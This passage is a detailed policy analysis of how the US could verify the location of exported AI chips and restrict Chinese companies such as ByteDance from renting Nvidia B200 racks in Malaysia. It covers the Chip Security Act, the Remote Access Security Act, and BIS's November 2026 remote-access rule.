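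Inspectors therefore need to check that the machines work and that the labels are genuine. Each advanced AI chip also has a unique cryptographic key, which it can use to prove its identity when switched on. This key is much harder to copy than a sticker with a serial number.

They would not have to test all 36,000 chips. If a fraction *f* of the chips is missing or fake, the probability that a random sample of *n* chips includes at least one of them is about:

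1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 360 chips, or 1%, were missing, a sample of 300 would reveal at least one missing chip 95% of the time. If only 72 were missing, the contents of one rack, the same sample would do so just 45% of the time, and inspectors would have to test about 1,500 to reach 95% again. A modest inspection could therefore rule out large-scale diversion on the day of the visit, but it could easily miss the loss of a single rack.

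**Return requests.** BIS could instead choose chips at random and require the owner to send them to a nearby US embassy within 24 to 48 hours, which leaves little time to bring a chip back from another country. At Aolani, each request would probably remove a whole GB200 module, and so at least two chips. Operators already replace faulty hardware, so a few requests should cause little disruption. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 older Nvidia GPUs in which about 0.45% needed replacing each year. At that rate, Aolani would replace about 160 chips a year.

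Those replacements also make inspection harder. The chips that fail in a year would fill more than two racks, so an owner could report working chips as broken and sell them. BIS would have to track discarded chips as well as the ones in use.

Nvidia offers optional software for managing large numbers of GPUs, apparently the product called Fleet Intelligence in Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing a way to estimate a chip's location, and reportedly plans to introduce it on Blackwell chips. Aolani could use both on all 500 racks to keep a nearly continuous record of which chips were running and roughly where. But an operator that planned to divert chips could choose not to install optional software, and a chip that stops reporting may be broken or switched off rather than diverted.

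**Timing-based checks.** A server at a known location sends the chip a message that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go there and back, which gives a limit on how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a server in Johor got a reply within 3 milliseconds, the chip would have to be within 300 kilometres. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 38 milliseconds to reply. A slow reply proves little, because a busy network also causes delays. The method could not reliably distinguish Johor from neighbouring Singapore, but it could show that a chip was not in China.

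Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million to develop and the network of servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The higher annual figure is only 0.5% of the reported cost of Aolani's hardware, and the network could also check many other clusters. But someone who controlled part of the network could distort the measurements. And because the chips can't reply until they are installed and connected, the method would miss any racks that disappeared from a warehouse or on the way to Malaysia.

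| Method | Effectiveness, as Avellar and Grunewald rate it | What it could show for the 500 racks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Low | Aivres shipped the racks to the declared address | People can forge documents, and these say little about what happens after delivery |
| Site inspection | High | The racks are there and a sample of the chips is genuine | It is expensive and covers only the day of the visit |
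| Live or recorded video | Medium | The racks are in place and nobody is removing them | The operator could stage the scene or use AI to fake it |
| Return requests | High | The chosen chips were still in the country | Each request takes working hardware out of use |
| Timing-based checks | High | The running chips are near Johor | They miss chips in storage or in transit |

Electricity use is a cruder check. Removing 50 racks would cut the cluster's consumption by about 6 MW, but a fall in customer demand could look similar. Avellar and Grunewald recommend combining several methods, with continuous timing checks and inspections when something looks wrong. BIS has a small budget and outdated technology for this work, and the private auditors who could do it instead have no accreditation system yet.

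These methods locate the chips but do not identify the customer. Aolani's racks could pass every check in the table even if ByteDance were using all of them. To find out who was renting the chips, auditors would have to examine Aolani's customer records and how much computing capacity it assigned to each one.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Secretary require location checks for exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. Under the draft, these checks could be inspections, company statements or timing signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A company's statement about its own chips would add little to what Aolani already says.

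The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who supports the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could meet them. Nvidia did not respond to *MIT Technology Review*'s request to confirm this, and Foster says the company never put anything in writing. His account is still plausible, because developers have already built a rudimentary form of tracking for the H100 and Nvidia is working on its own version.

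On 3 December 2026 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, agreed to attach three chip export bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) calls the AI Overwatch Act, which would temporarily ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China, the most important of the three. The Chip Security Act is probably another, since it was one of three chip bills being considered for the defence package in November.

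If the Chip Security Act becomes law, it may apply only to new exports and not to any racks that Aivres has already delivered to Aolani. Nvidia could still add timing checks to installed chips through a software update, but Aolani would have to agree to install it, or Nvidia would need a way to force it to.

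## The American debate over renting chips to Chinese companies

Checks on chips' locations would not have stopped ByteDance from using B200s in Malaysia, because the plan did not involve moving the chips. Washington had been debating whether Chinese companies should be allowed to use such chips remotely at all for years before the Journal's story, and the House of Representatives had already voted to let BIS restrict remote access.

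### Responses to the ByteDance deal

Nvidia gave the fullest public defence. Its spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that the export rules "by design" let companies build and run clouds outside controlled countries, and that winning those clouds' business would bring tens of billions of dollars and well-paid jobs to the United States. The spokesperson argued that export controls had handed the Chinese market to Nvidia's foreign rivals, and warned against making "the same mistake across all of Asia".

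The 2023 rules left room for companies without a Chinese parent to build data centres in Malaysia, so "by design" is partly right. But BIS left rental open despite its own stated concerns, which is not quite the same as intending to allow it. Nvidia's vetting of cloud partners also does not settle whether a partner should rent its chips to a customer that could not lawfully buy them.

Neither the Commerce Department nor the White House is known to have commented on the deal. Tanna and Christy quote Nvidia and Aolani but no American official. Commerce's most closely related statement was its guidance of 31 May, which confirmed that suppliers needed a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries but did not address rental. According to GMA Network's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms*, such subsidiaries, in places like Malaysia, may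 already have been receiving the chips.

A senior White House official did complain about remote access that summer, but the target was Moonshot. After the company released its Kimi K3 model in July, the official accused it of illegally obtaining Nvidia's best chips and of also accessing them remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand, as Stanciuc reports. In early September the US and China were planning their first official AI talks of President Trump's second term. According to *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026), the agenda was cyberattacks, shared threat intelligence and the copying of American models. Offshore rental was not on it, although Pao thought the talks could change the policy.

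The House Select Committee on China, chaired by Michigan Republican John Moolenaar, cited the deal in a report that was public by mid-April and called Aolani an "offshore compute conduit" for ByteDance. The committee took its facts from press coverage, so its report is not independent confirmation of the deal.

The committee described the practice as bypassing export controls, but it put the finding in a part of the report called "What China Can Buy", separate from smuggling and other evasion, and so treated the rental as lawful. It called restrictions on cloud access "non-existent", which was roughly accurate for an ordinary commercial customer like ByteDance. As a general claim it was overstated, because the rules on weapons and military intelligence still applied and H200 licences came with conditions on remote users.

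No individual member of Congress is known to have commented separately on Aolani. The lawmakers who led the legislation, including Mike Lawler and Josh Gottheimer, spoke about Chinese companies and cloud computing in general.

### Cutting a customer off

Egan and Heim (2023) made the first full case for renting chips rather than selling them, while calling for more oversight of rentals, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They were responding to a bill that would have banned support for remote use of controlled chips by anyone in China or Macau, and they opposed a blanket ban. They argued that once a company exports a chip, nobody can take it back or control what the buyer does with it, and the buyer can combine it with others into a larger machine. By contrast, they said, a cloud customer gets only computing power at a given moment, which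 the provider can reduce or switch off.

A company that owned 36,000 B200s would get 180,000 chip-years of computing if the chips stayed useful for five years. A tenant whose access to the same number of chips ended after one year would get 36,000 chip-years, a fifth as much, and would have no chips to keep or resell.

Switching off rented chips does not take back the models a customer has already trained on them. ByteDance could copy a finished model to China in minutes and keep using it there, so a government that waited for evidence of a dangerous model before acting would probably be too late. One remedy would be to control the model as well as the chips. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* describes a 2024 bill that would have let BIS control exports of certain AI systems. The bill did not become law.

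The argument also depends on who can cut off a customer's access. Egan and Heim wrote about a market in which most cloud providers were American and therefore subject to American regulation. Aolani is a Singaporean company that would have lost a very large customer by cutting ByteDance off, and no US rule on ordinary commercial rental required it to do so between March and October 2026.

The US government still had informal power over companies like Aolani, because they need a steady supply of Nvidia chips. In 2024 it made the Emirati AI company G42 sell its stakes in Chinese companies, including ByteDance, to keep its access to those chips and secure a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft, according to The Decoder. The case shows that pressure on a foreign cloud company can work without a rule on rental. But it requires a separate negotiation with each company, and it is weaker against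 a neocloud that already has all the chips it wants.

A deeper difficulty is that Egan and Heim compared rented chips with exported ones, when ByteDance could not lawfully buy B200s in March 2026. The practical choice for the US government was between letting ByteDance rent them and denying it Blackwell chips altogether. Egan and Heim's comparison is persuasive, and being able to cut ByteDance off did make the rental less risky than a sale would have been, but that was not by itself a reason to allow the rental.

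### What the owner can see

Egan and Heim's second point was that a cloud provider knows how much computing each customer uses. Providers bill by the hour for each chip, so they can estimate the size of a training run without looking at the customer's data:

total operations = number of chips × hours × 3,600 × operations per second per chip

At the speed measured in Nvidia's test, 10²⁶ operations would take about 26.5 million chip-hours. ByteDance would reach that figure after using all 36,000 chips for 31 days, and Aolani would be able to see this from its bills.

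How busy a cluster is does not show whether a customer is training a model or running it for millions of users, because both can keep the chips busy around the clock. Egan and Heim acknowledge that a provider can ask a customer about its plans but may struggle to verify the answer. Some cloud services use encryption and special hardware to make it technically impossible for the provider to see the customer's data. A customer's pattern of use gives a clue, and so does the way it wants its chips connected, because training needs fast links between many chips. These clues would be less useful for a customer that wanted to do both kinds of work on NVL72 racks, as ByteDance reportedly did.

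This weakens the rules on weapons and military intelligence, which depend on what the owner knows.

Egan and Heim proposed a know-your-customer scheme modelled on banking. Above a set amount of computing, a provider would have to verify the customer's identity and ultimate owners, ask what the computing was for, watch for unexpected changes in use and report high-risk customers to the US government. They suggested an initial threshold of roughly the amount needed to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, so that the scheme would affect only a handful of projects.

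ByteDance's rentals are a good test of the idea. The name on the Norwegian contract was Spring, a company in Singapore. A check on Spring's ultimate owners should have led the provider to ByteDance, if the *Financial Times* is right about who owns Spring. But ByteDance also reportedly rented or planned to rent from several providers, and none of them would see its total use. Egan and Heim anticipated this problem, which resembles what banks call structuring, where a customer splits a large transaction into pieces too small to report. They wanted providers to share information but warned that American competition law might hinder this.

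The proposal would not have stopped the Malaysian plan even with perfect customer checks, because it recommended withholding large amounts of computing from companies on the Entity List, and ByteDance was not on it. US officials would have received a record of ByteDance's rentals and could have decided later whether to restrict them. In March 2026 Aolani probably knew who its largest customer was and how many chips that customer wanted, but no general American or Malaysian rule required it to tell anyone.

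### American sales

Nvidia's claim about tens of billions of dollars is plausible for the whole region. The Malaysian order was worth about $2.5 billion, so eight orders of that size would total $20 billion. Megaspeed alone had reportedly imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware. Some of that money would go outside the United States, since much of the manufacturing is in Asia and Aivres is partly Chinese-owned.

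How much Nvidia would lose from a ban depends on whether it has other buyers for the same chips. The Select Committee argued that it had more than enough. Advanced chip packaging was a serious bottleneck, and all three major makers of memory for AI chips had warned that demand in 2026 would exceed supply. If Nvidia has a buyer for every chip it can make, blocking one order mostly changes who gets the chips. The committee was objecting to H200 sales to China, but the same reasoning applies to Blackwell chips for ByteDance.

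Once supply catches up, losing Chinese tenants would cost Nvidia sales, and it might find them hard to win back. Cloud companies in Malaysia would be hurt sooner, because Chinese tenants help them pay for their buildings and borrow money. But under a ban on Chinese tenants, Nvidia could still supply clouds in Asia for everyone else, so the ban would not repeat "across all of Asia" what happened in China. Nvidia reportedly told its partners in November to keep Chinese business below half, which suggests it thought it could manage with less.

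### Chinese chips as the alternative

Egan and Heim warned that a ban could make China concentrate entirely on its own chips, or find access elsewhere. Supporters of rental add that Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips keep writing software for them. This fits the Select Committee's own finding that most Chinese AI companies still depend on CUDA, the software used to program Nvidia chips, while the Chinese alternatives are split among a dozen chipmakers with incompatible software. A ban would give those companies a strong reason to pay for the switch to Chinese chips.

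However, Beijing was already pushing Chinese companies to use Chinese chips when renting chips abroad was legal, so continued rental would not have ended that campaign.

Manufacturing capacity, rather than demand, also limits the supply of Chinese chips for now. US officials estimated that Huawei could produce no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. According to the committee, Huawei's leading chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, was generally considered comparable to Nvidia's H100. On that basis, the reported Malaysian cluster, at about 91,000 H100 equivalents, would equal about 45% of Huawei's estimated maximum output for that year. Huawei's output has probably grown since, but ByteDance could not have quickly replaced a cluster of that size with Chinese chips.

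A ban might therefore slow Chinese developers for a few years and strengthen Huawei afterwards. Which effect matters more depends on how soon Chinese factories can catch up and how much the next few years of AI development matter compared with later years. People who expect very powerful AI soon have more reason to support a ban, even if it helps Huawei in the 2030s.

Smuggling is another alternative to legal rental, so a ban on rental could increase demand for smuggled chips. But legal rental had not ended smuggling by late 2025, when The Information reported that DeepSeek was training models on thousands of Blackwell chips that smugglers had shipped to China from data centres in South-East Asia. A company may prefer smuggled chips even when it can rent, because it wants full control of its chips or doesn't want a foreign provider to know how much computing power it uses.

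### China's total computing power

The opponents' basic point is that a B200 in Malaysia trains a model just as well for a company that rents it as for one that owns it, which is hard to dispute. The Select Committee made the same argument, and reports that Chinese companies tend to train their best models abroad support it.

Kimi K3 became the example that worried officials most, because it scored nearly as well as the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But it is limited evidence about the effect of rental, because the White House official accused Moonshot of both obtaining chips illegally and using chips remotely, and did not say how much each had contributed. If Moonshot trained the model mostly on smuggled chips, a rule on rental would not have prevented it.

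Export controls are meant to limit China's total computing power, so how much rental adds to it matters more. *How will the chip loophole closure affect China's AI development?* (Lim, 2026) cites an Institute for Progress estimate that overseas remote access would account for over a fifth of that total. In October, the think tank projected a share of about a third at the end of 2027. To replace rentals, China would need 25% more computing power at home if they supply a fifth of the total, and 50% more if they supply a third.

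These estimates count all rented chips towards China's capacity, but ByteDance does about a quarter of its business outside China and reportedly wanted the Malaysian chips partly to serve customers around the world. Chips serving overseas users are not training Chinese models. However, ByteDance could switch them to training at any time, and running overseas services on rented chips would free its other chips for training.

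Defenders of rental see Chinese companies' dependence on American chips as an advantage, because the US government can threaten to cut off access. The Select Committee complained that Washington had not fully used China's reliance on foreign technology. But the government can make this threat only while the rentals continue, and carrying it out would give Chinese companies a strong reason not to rely on American chips again.

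These arguments are compatible with policies between a ban and no restriction. BIS could allow small rentals and require a licence for large ones, as its November rule does, or require providers to report what Chinese customers rent. The case for some restriction is stronger for a cluster of 36,000 chips than for a startup's rental of 50, because the cluster adds far more to China's computing capacity and takes far longer to replace.

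### The Remote Access Security Act

The main bill on chip rental was the Remote Access Security Act (RASA), which Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced in April 2025 with the Texas Democrat Jasmine Crockett. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51 to 0, according to Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). On 12 January 2026 Lawler asked the House to suspend its normal rules and pass the bill, according to Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). This procedure bars floor amendments and requires a two-thirds majority. The House passed the bill 369 to 22.

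The bill would add remote access to the activities that BIS may control under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so that BIS could require licences for it and punish violations. The bill would not itself ban any rental. The law firm Freshfields explains in *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) that BIS would choose which items, countries, customers and uses to cover, where it considered a restriction necessary for national security. According to Bill Sponsor's *Remote Access Security Act*, BIS would have to keep congressional committees informed about its regulations, including their economic impact, but would not need the committees' approval.

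According to CongressDocket, a site that summarises legislation, the definition of remote access covers a foreign person's use of an item under US jurisdiction through a network from somewhere other than the item's location, and any other form of access that the Commerce Department specifies in its regulations. Freshfields adds that the user must have known about the remote access or been negligent in not knowing.

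The first part of the definition would cover most use of Aolani's racks, though not all of it:

| Who is using the chips in Malaysia | Remote access under the first part of the definition? |
|---|---|
| A ByteDance engineer in Beijing | Yes |
| An Aolani technician in Singapore | Yes, so BIS would have to write its rule to leave such work alone |
| A ByteDance engineer who has flown to Malaysia and works inside the data centre | No, but BIS could add this kind of access by regulation |
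| An American employee at ByteDance's office in San Jose | Unclear, because the employee is American but the company is foreign |

The definition also covers not just AI chips but anything under US export jurisdiction, including software, so BIS could regulate much more than the sponsors say they intend. Freshfields notes that the sponsors are mainly concerned with Chinese companies' access to computing for AI.

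Supporters disagreed about whether BIS needed the bill. In *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the advocacy group FDD Action says BIS had no authority to require a licence when someone trained a model remotely on controlled chips. The Select Committee thought BIS could already require licences for cloud access, but said the bill would "simplify" the job. It asked Congress to tell BIS to do so by restricting what American companies and citizens may do, for cloud providers in the United States, and how recipients may use chips after export, for chips abroad.

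The second restriction would cover Aolani. BIS would require Aivres to get a licence to ship racks to a data centre if the owner planned to rent them to a Chinese company. This would restrict the hardware, which BIS has clear authority to control, so BIS would not have to treat ByteDance's log-in as an export. The restriction would be harder to apply to racks that have already left the United States. RASA would give BIS firmer authority over the rental itself, and so a better chance of defending a rule in court.

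The bill reached the Senate on 13 January and went to the Banking Committee. PolicySoup's bill tracker, *Remote Access Security Act*, had listed no further action as of June. The Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and the Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons are sponsoring a companion bill. In July Freshfields said the legislation had a "meaningful chance" of becoming law, perhaps as part of the annual defence bill.

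RASA had not passed the Senate by mid-November, and is not known to have passed since. It is unclear whether it is one of the three chip export bills that Senator Tim Scott agreed on 3 December to attach to the defence bill. An earlier version stalled in the Senate in 2024. If this one does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

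### The Cloud Security Act

Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Moolenaar introduced a much narrower bill on 26 June 2026. The Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026) presents it as a response to adversaries renting restricted chips from American cloud companies. IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026) explains that existing law prevents these companies from giving the government their customers' content or records. A provider that reports a Chinese customer for suspected misuse of its service may therefore be breaking the law. The bill would let providers voluntarily report such suspicions to the Commerce Department.

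Moolenaar said the bill "will require" companies to verify their users' identities, but the IANS account describes no such requirement. His announcement, *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026), describes giving providers tools to flag suspicious behaviour and report misuse, which fits a voluntary scheme better than a mandatory one.

The bill would not have affected the Malaysian plan, because it applies to American cloud providers and Aolani is not one. Even if it had applied, Aolani would have had no obvious misuse to report, since ByteDance's reported use of the chips was legal.

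Even in the United States, a provider has little financial reason to report a customer that pays it hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Banks are a discouraging precedent. Egan and Heim recount that American banks largely ignored a legal duty to report large transactions from 1972 to 1985, because regulators did not enforce it. Reporting rose sharply only after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. The Cloud Security Act would remove an obstacle for providers that want to report, but it would do nothing to get unwilling providers to report.

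### Commerce starts drafting a rule

While the Senate considered RASA, the Commerce Department wavered on tighter controls. In March 2026, the month of the Journal's story, it announced a tiered licensing system for exports of advanced AI chips, then withdrew it a little over a week later after the American AI industry objected (Tom's Hardware, *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*). Stanciuc reports that the department also shelved draft rules, including one that would have restricted sales to Malaysia and Thailand over fears that chips would be diverted. Some officials had long wanted to restrict remote access, but the administration was allowing H200 sales to China.

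Kimi K3 seems to have shifted the debate. According to Bloomberg, nobody had coordinated the White House official's accusation with Commerce. A few days after the accusation, the enforcement arm of BIS began reviewing Chinese companies' access to Nvidia chips abroad. It started compiling one list of countries with black markets that moved chips into China and another of countries where Chinese companies used the chips remotely. Black markets are a normal subject for investigators, but the second list was an odd assignment for an enforcement office because remote use was legal. It makes more sense as preparation for a new policy.

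In late August, The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* reported that the administration was drafting a rule to limit China's remote access to AI chips. According to Tom's Hardware's account of the report, the rule would target access through Thailand and Singapore. The account does not mention Malaysia, where Aolani planned to put ByteDance's chips, though Aolani's headquarters are in Singapore. The Commerce Department might show the draft to trade groups as early as September, but it was uncertain whether the department had the legal authority to issue the rule without an act of Congress.

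## The November 2026 rule and what it does to the deal

On 15 November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* without waiting for the Senate to pass the Remote Access Security Act. Nvidia's chief executive had resigned days earlier over ties to a former Megaspeed executive. The rule has been in force since 19 November. Because it is an interim final rule, it took effect before the public had commented on it.

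The rule affects the Malaysian plan through two separate controls. The data centre control requires a licence for advanced chips going to a foreign data centre that supplies a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. The country control requires a licence for advanced chips going to non-American recipients in Malaysia and four other countries, regardless of who the data centre's customers are.

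The limit on remote access applies to data centres worldwide, including the ones ByteDance uses in Norway and Iceland. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes the rule in its subheading as blocking remote access in five countries, but explains in the text that it goes further.

### The data centre control

Under the data centre control, as BIS sets it out, a company needs a licence when all of these are true:

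1. It exports advanced chips, reexports them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country.
2. The chips are for a data centre that will give another company direct or indirect access to a "significant" volume of computing power.
3. That other company, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country such as China.
4. The company sending or transferring the chips knows this.

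The word "indirect" means Aolani cannot avoid the rule by renting the racks to a reseller that rents them to ByteDance. As usual in export law, "knows" includes being aware that something is highly probable.

The control also covers chips inside foreign-made products. US rules normally exempt foreign goods that contain only a small share of controlled American content, but Morrison Foerster notes that this exemption doesn't apply here. A server built in Taiwan would therefore need a licence on the same terms as one from California.

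On a plain reading, the licence requirement depends on who uses the data centre, not who uses the particular chips. If ByteDance rented 50 racks in a building, a supplier would need a licence to send another rack there even if a Malaysian bank was going to use it. Aolani mostly puts its chips in other companies' buildings, so if BIS treats the whole building as the data centre, Aolani's deliveries could require a licence because another tenant has a large Chinese customer.

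The control does not seem to cover chips in the United States, because nobody exports them. ByteDance could in principle rent the same number of B200s in Texas without triggering the control. The House Select Committee on China had wanted BIS to restrict American clouds as well.

### How much computing power is "significant"

The threshold is 12 million units of aggregate TPP, the measure of computing performance that BIS already uses for single chips. The calculation is simple if every chip is the same model:

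aggregate TPP = number of chips × TPP of each chip

A B200 has a TPP of 40,000, so 300 of them total 12 million. The licence requirement applies above that figure, starting with the 301st chip. Four NVL72 racks hold 288 chips, just below the threshold, and a fifth brings the total to 360. Press accounts therefore put the limit at about four racks.

| Chip | TPP | Chips at the threshold | Equivalent hardware |
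|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | about 15,800 | about 760 | 95 eight-chip servers |
| B200 | 40,000 | 300 | 4.2 NVL72 racks |
| B300 | about 60,000 | about 200 | 2.8 NVL72 racks |

The B300 figure is higher because BIS counts whichever number format gives the highest result, and Nvidia rates the B300's 4-bit speed at about 1.5 times the B200's.

No plausible version of the ByteDance plan fits under the threshold. The reported Malaysian cluster has an aggregate TPP of 1.44 billion, which is 120 times the threshold. A cluster half that size would still be at 60 times the threshold, and the 2,304 B200s in the Norwegian loan agreement are at nearly eight times.

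BIS says it wants to keep Chinese companies from getting enough computing power to train or run advanced models. The limit is low enough to do that for training. At the speed in Nvidia's test, 300 B200s working all year would complete about 10²⁵ operations, so they would need about ten years to reach the 10²⁶ that Grok-3 passed in early 2025. The limit restricts running finished models less, since 300 chips can serve a sizeable chatbot.

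A company can't get around the threshold by spreading its chips over several connected sites. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS counts "linked data centers" together, meaning facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system. ByteDance could still rent four racks in each of 125 unconnected data centres, or 36,000 chips in all, and run chatbots on them, but it couldn't use them to train one large model.

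Aggregate TPP measures how much hardware a customer can use, not for how long, so renting 310 B200s for a day would apparently exceed the limit while renting 290 for five years would not. It is also unclear whether BIS adds separate Chinese customers together, because it describes the recipient as "an entity" in some places and as "companies" in others. If it combines them, ten startups renting 50 B200s each would put a data centre over the limit, although none came close alone. Morrison Foerster suggests that industry comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up sites.

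### Why BIS controls the chips and not the service

BIS attached the restriction to the hardware. Nobody may deliver B200s to Aolani, so it can't get them to rent out. BIS could instead have declared that giving ByteDance remote access is itself an export, but that would have meant abandoning the position it had taken since 2009. It would also have invited a court challenge while Congress was still considering a bill to give BIS that power.

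The headquarters test is an end-user control, meaning that it depends on who receives the chips. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) places it in section 744.23 of the export regulations. The data centre control, in section 744.24, is an end-use control, which depends on what the recipient will do with the chips. BIS has long used end-use controls for goods that might go into weapons programmes. In this case, the restricted use is supplying computing power to a Chinese company.

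This works well for new deliveries but less well for racks already in Malaysia. For those, BIS relies on the idea of an in-country transfer, which the 2018 export control law defines to include a change in an item's use. Suppose Aolani had bought 100 racks for a Japanese customer and switched them to ByteDance in December. The racks would not have moved or changed owner, but under the new rule Aolani would have needed a licence first. Morrison Foerster adds that the licence requirement applies even if the company holding the chips had no part in the original export.

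At that point BIS comes very close to regulating the cloud service itself. A company challenging the rule in court would probably start by arguing that a new customer logging in is not a new use of the machine. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes the rule as materially narrowing BIS's earlier position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it.

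### Checks on owners and customers

Data centres and chip exporters must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers. They have to find out whether anyone in China, Macau or the other D:5 countries owns part of a customer or controls it, even through other companies. This goes further than the licence test, which covers only headquarters and ultimate parents. A Singapore startup with a Chinese investor holding 20% would not necessarily count as Chinese under that test, but its cloud provider would still have to identify the investor.

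In the Malaysian chain, Aivres would have to ask about Aolani's owners and customers, and Aolani would have to check its customers too. A contract with a company like Spring, ByteDance's reported subsidiary in Singapore, should no longer be enough by itself. Aivres's Chinese shareholder doesn't excuse it from these checks or disqualify it from making them.

The checks also affect companies that have no connection to China. An exporter sending a single server to a German data centre now has reason to ask whether another tenant there is Chinese and how many chips that tenant uses. Many data centre operators treat that information as confidential.

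### Recommendation systems and TikTok

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online retailers and social media companies" from the data centre control because it doesn't think they pose the same threat to national security. TikTok's main feed is probably the best-known example. ByteDance could therefore rent more than 300 B200s abroad to choose videos for TikTok users without the provider needing a data centre licence.

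The exemption would not cover the plan the Journal described, because AI research and products such as Dola and Seedance are not recommendation systems. It also applies only to the data centre control, so Aolani would still need a country licence to bring new chips into Malaysia for TikTok's feed.

The deal may be more useful to ByteDance indirectly. If TikTok's recommendations now run partly on chips that ByteDance owns, the company could move that work to rented chips and use its own for training. How much capacity this would free up is unknown, and many of ByteDance's own chips are in China, while TikTok's user data may be kept elsewhere.

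BIS will find the exemption hard to police. The same B200 can switch from ranking videos to training a language model, and a provider that can't see its customer's data would struggle to notice. The two uses are also getting harder to distinguish, since developers have begun building recommendation systems with the same kind of neural network as language models. If ByteDance trained a large model to understand videos and used it both to recommend them and to answer questions about them, it isn't obvious whether the exemption would cover the training.

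### Licences for five countries

The country control covers deliveries to or within Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. BIS says it chose them because of "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion." The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

The supplier doesn't need a country licence if the recipient, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in the United States. In exchange, the rule requires monthly reports, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Morrison Foerster explains that the company exporting or transferring the chips must file them.

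Aolani has its headquarters in Singapore, and there is no sign that it has an American parent. Having American customers probably wouldn't qualify it for the exemption either. The exemption extends to American "end users", but FriendliAI, a San Francisco company that rents computing power from Aolani, is probably not an end user in BIS's sense because it never receives a chip.

This exemption gives American clouds an advantage over companies like Aolani, but it doesn't let them rent freely to Chinese companies. If Oracle brings chips into Malaysia for Tencent, it avoids the country control but still needs a licence under the data centre control.

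### How BIS will decide, and by when

BIS says it will review applications under the data centre control case by case, which is more lenient than its policy on sales. If a ByteDance subsidiary applied to buy B200s for Malaysia, BIS would start from a presumption of denial, but it would review Aolani's application to install the same chips for ByteDance with no presumption either way. Renting therefore still has a small legal advantage over buying.

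Case-by-case review may not help much. BIS says the rule is meant to undermine Chinese companies' ability to use large numbers of advanced chips remotely, and approving 36,000 of them for one Chinese company would defeat that purpose. A modest cluster for a customer with a harmless purpose has a better chance of approval. BIS's opening summary of the rule states the case-by-case standard for the data centre control but not for the country control.

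| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | Both controls take effect |
| 19 December 2026 | The 30-day allowance for qualifying shipments already on the way ends |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold must have a licence to continue |

BIS can change an interim final rule after reading the comments, but it doesn't have to, and the February deadline comes only four weeks after comments close, so companies can't count on a revision in time.

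### Racks already running

Aolani had some NVL72 racks by July, according to Rafay (2026), but nobody outside the companies knows whether it has installed any for ByteDance. If ByteDance was using more than 300 B200s at an Aolani site before 19 November, the 90-day transition lets Aolani keep supplying it until 17 February 2027. Aolani must obtain a licence by then to continue. Under BIS's wording, having applied for one would not be enough.

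The rule could also cover the older H100 lease. If ByteDance rents more than about 760 H100s at one site or at linked sites, Aolani needs a licence for them. The number of H100s ByteDance rents isn't public, but Aolani's $100 million of hardware in March could have included several times 760.

BIS says that data centres that miss the deadline will "face future export restrictions". It doesn't say in its summary that they must stop serving the customer, or that continuing would be a violation. This is probably because a rack that served ByteDance before the rule and still does afterwards has not been exported, moved or put to a new use, so there is no new transaction for BIS to license. BIS can instead refuse to let the owner have more chips.

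That is a serious threat to Aolani. It has 22,000 chips on order and letters of intent for 500 MW of data centre space that would be useless without many more chips. A neocloud with no plans to expand would have less to fear, and might prefer to keep renting its chips to ByteDance until they were obsolete.

If Aolani doesn't get a licence and wants to stay on good terms with BIS, it can cut ByteDance back to four racks or find other customers. At the $2.36 an hour that the Norwegian contract suggests, four racks would bring in about $6 million a year, compared with about $740 million for the full 500. Selling the surplus racks would be difficult too, because a sale within Malaysia would require a country licence unless the buyer was American. That also makes the racks worth less as loan collateral.

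### Racks ordered but not delivered

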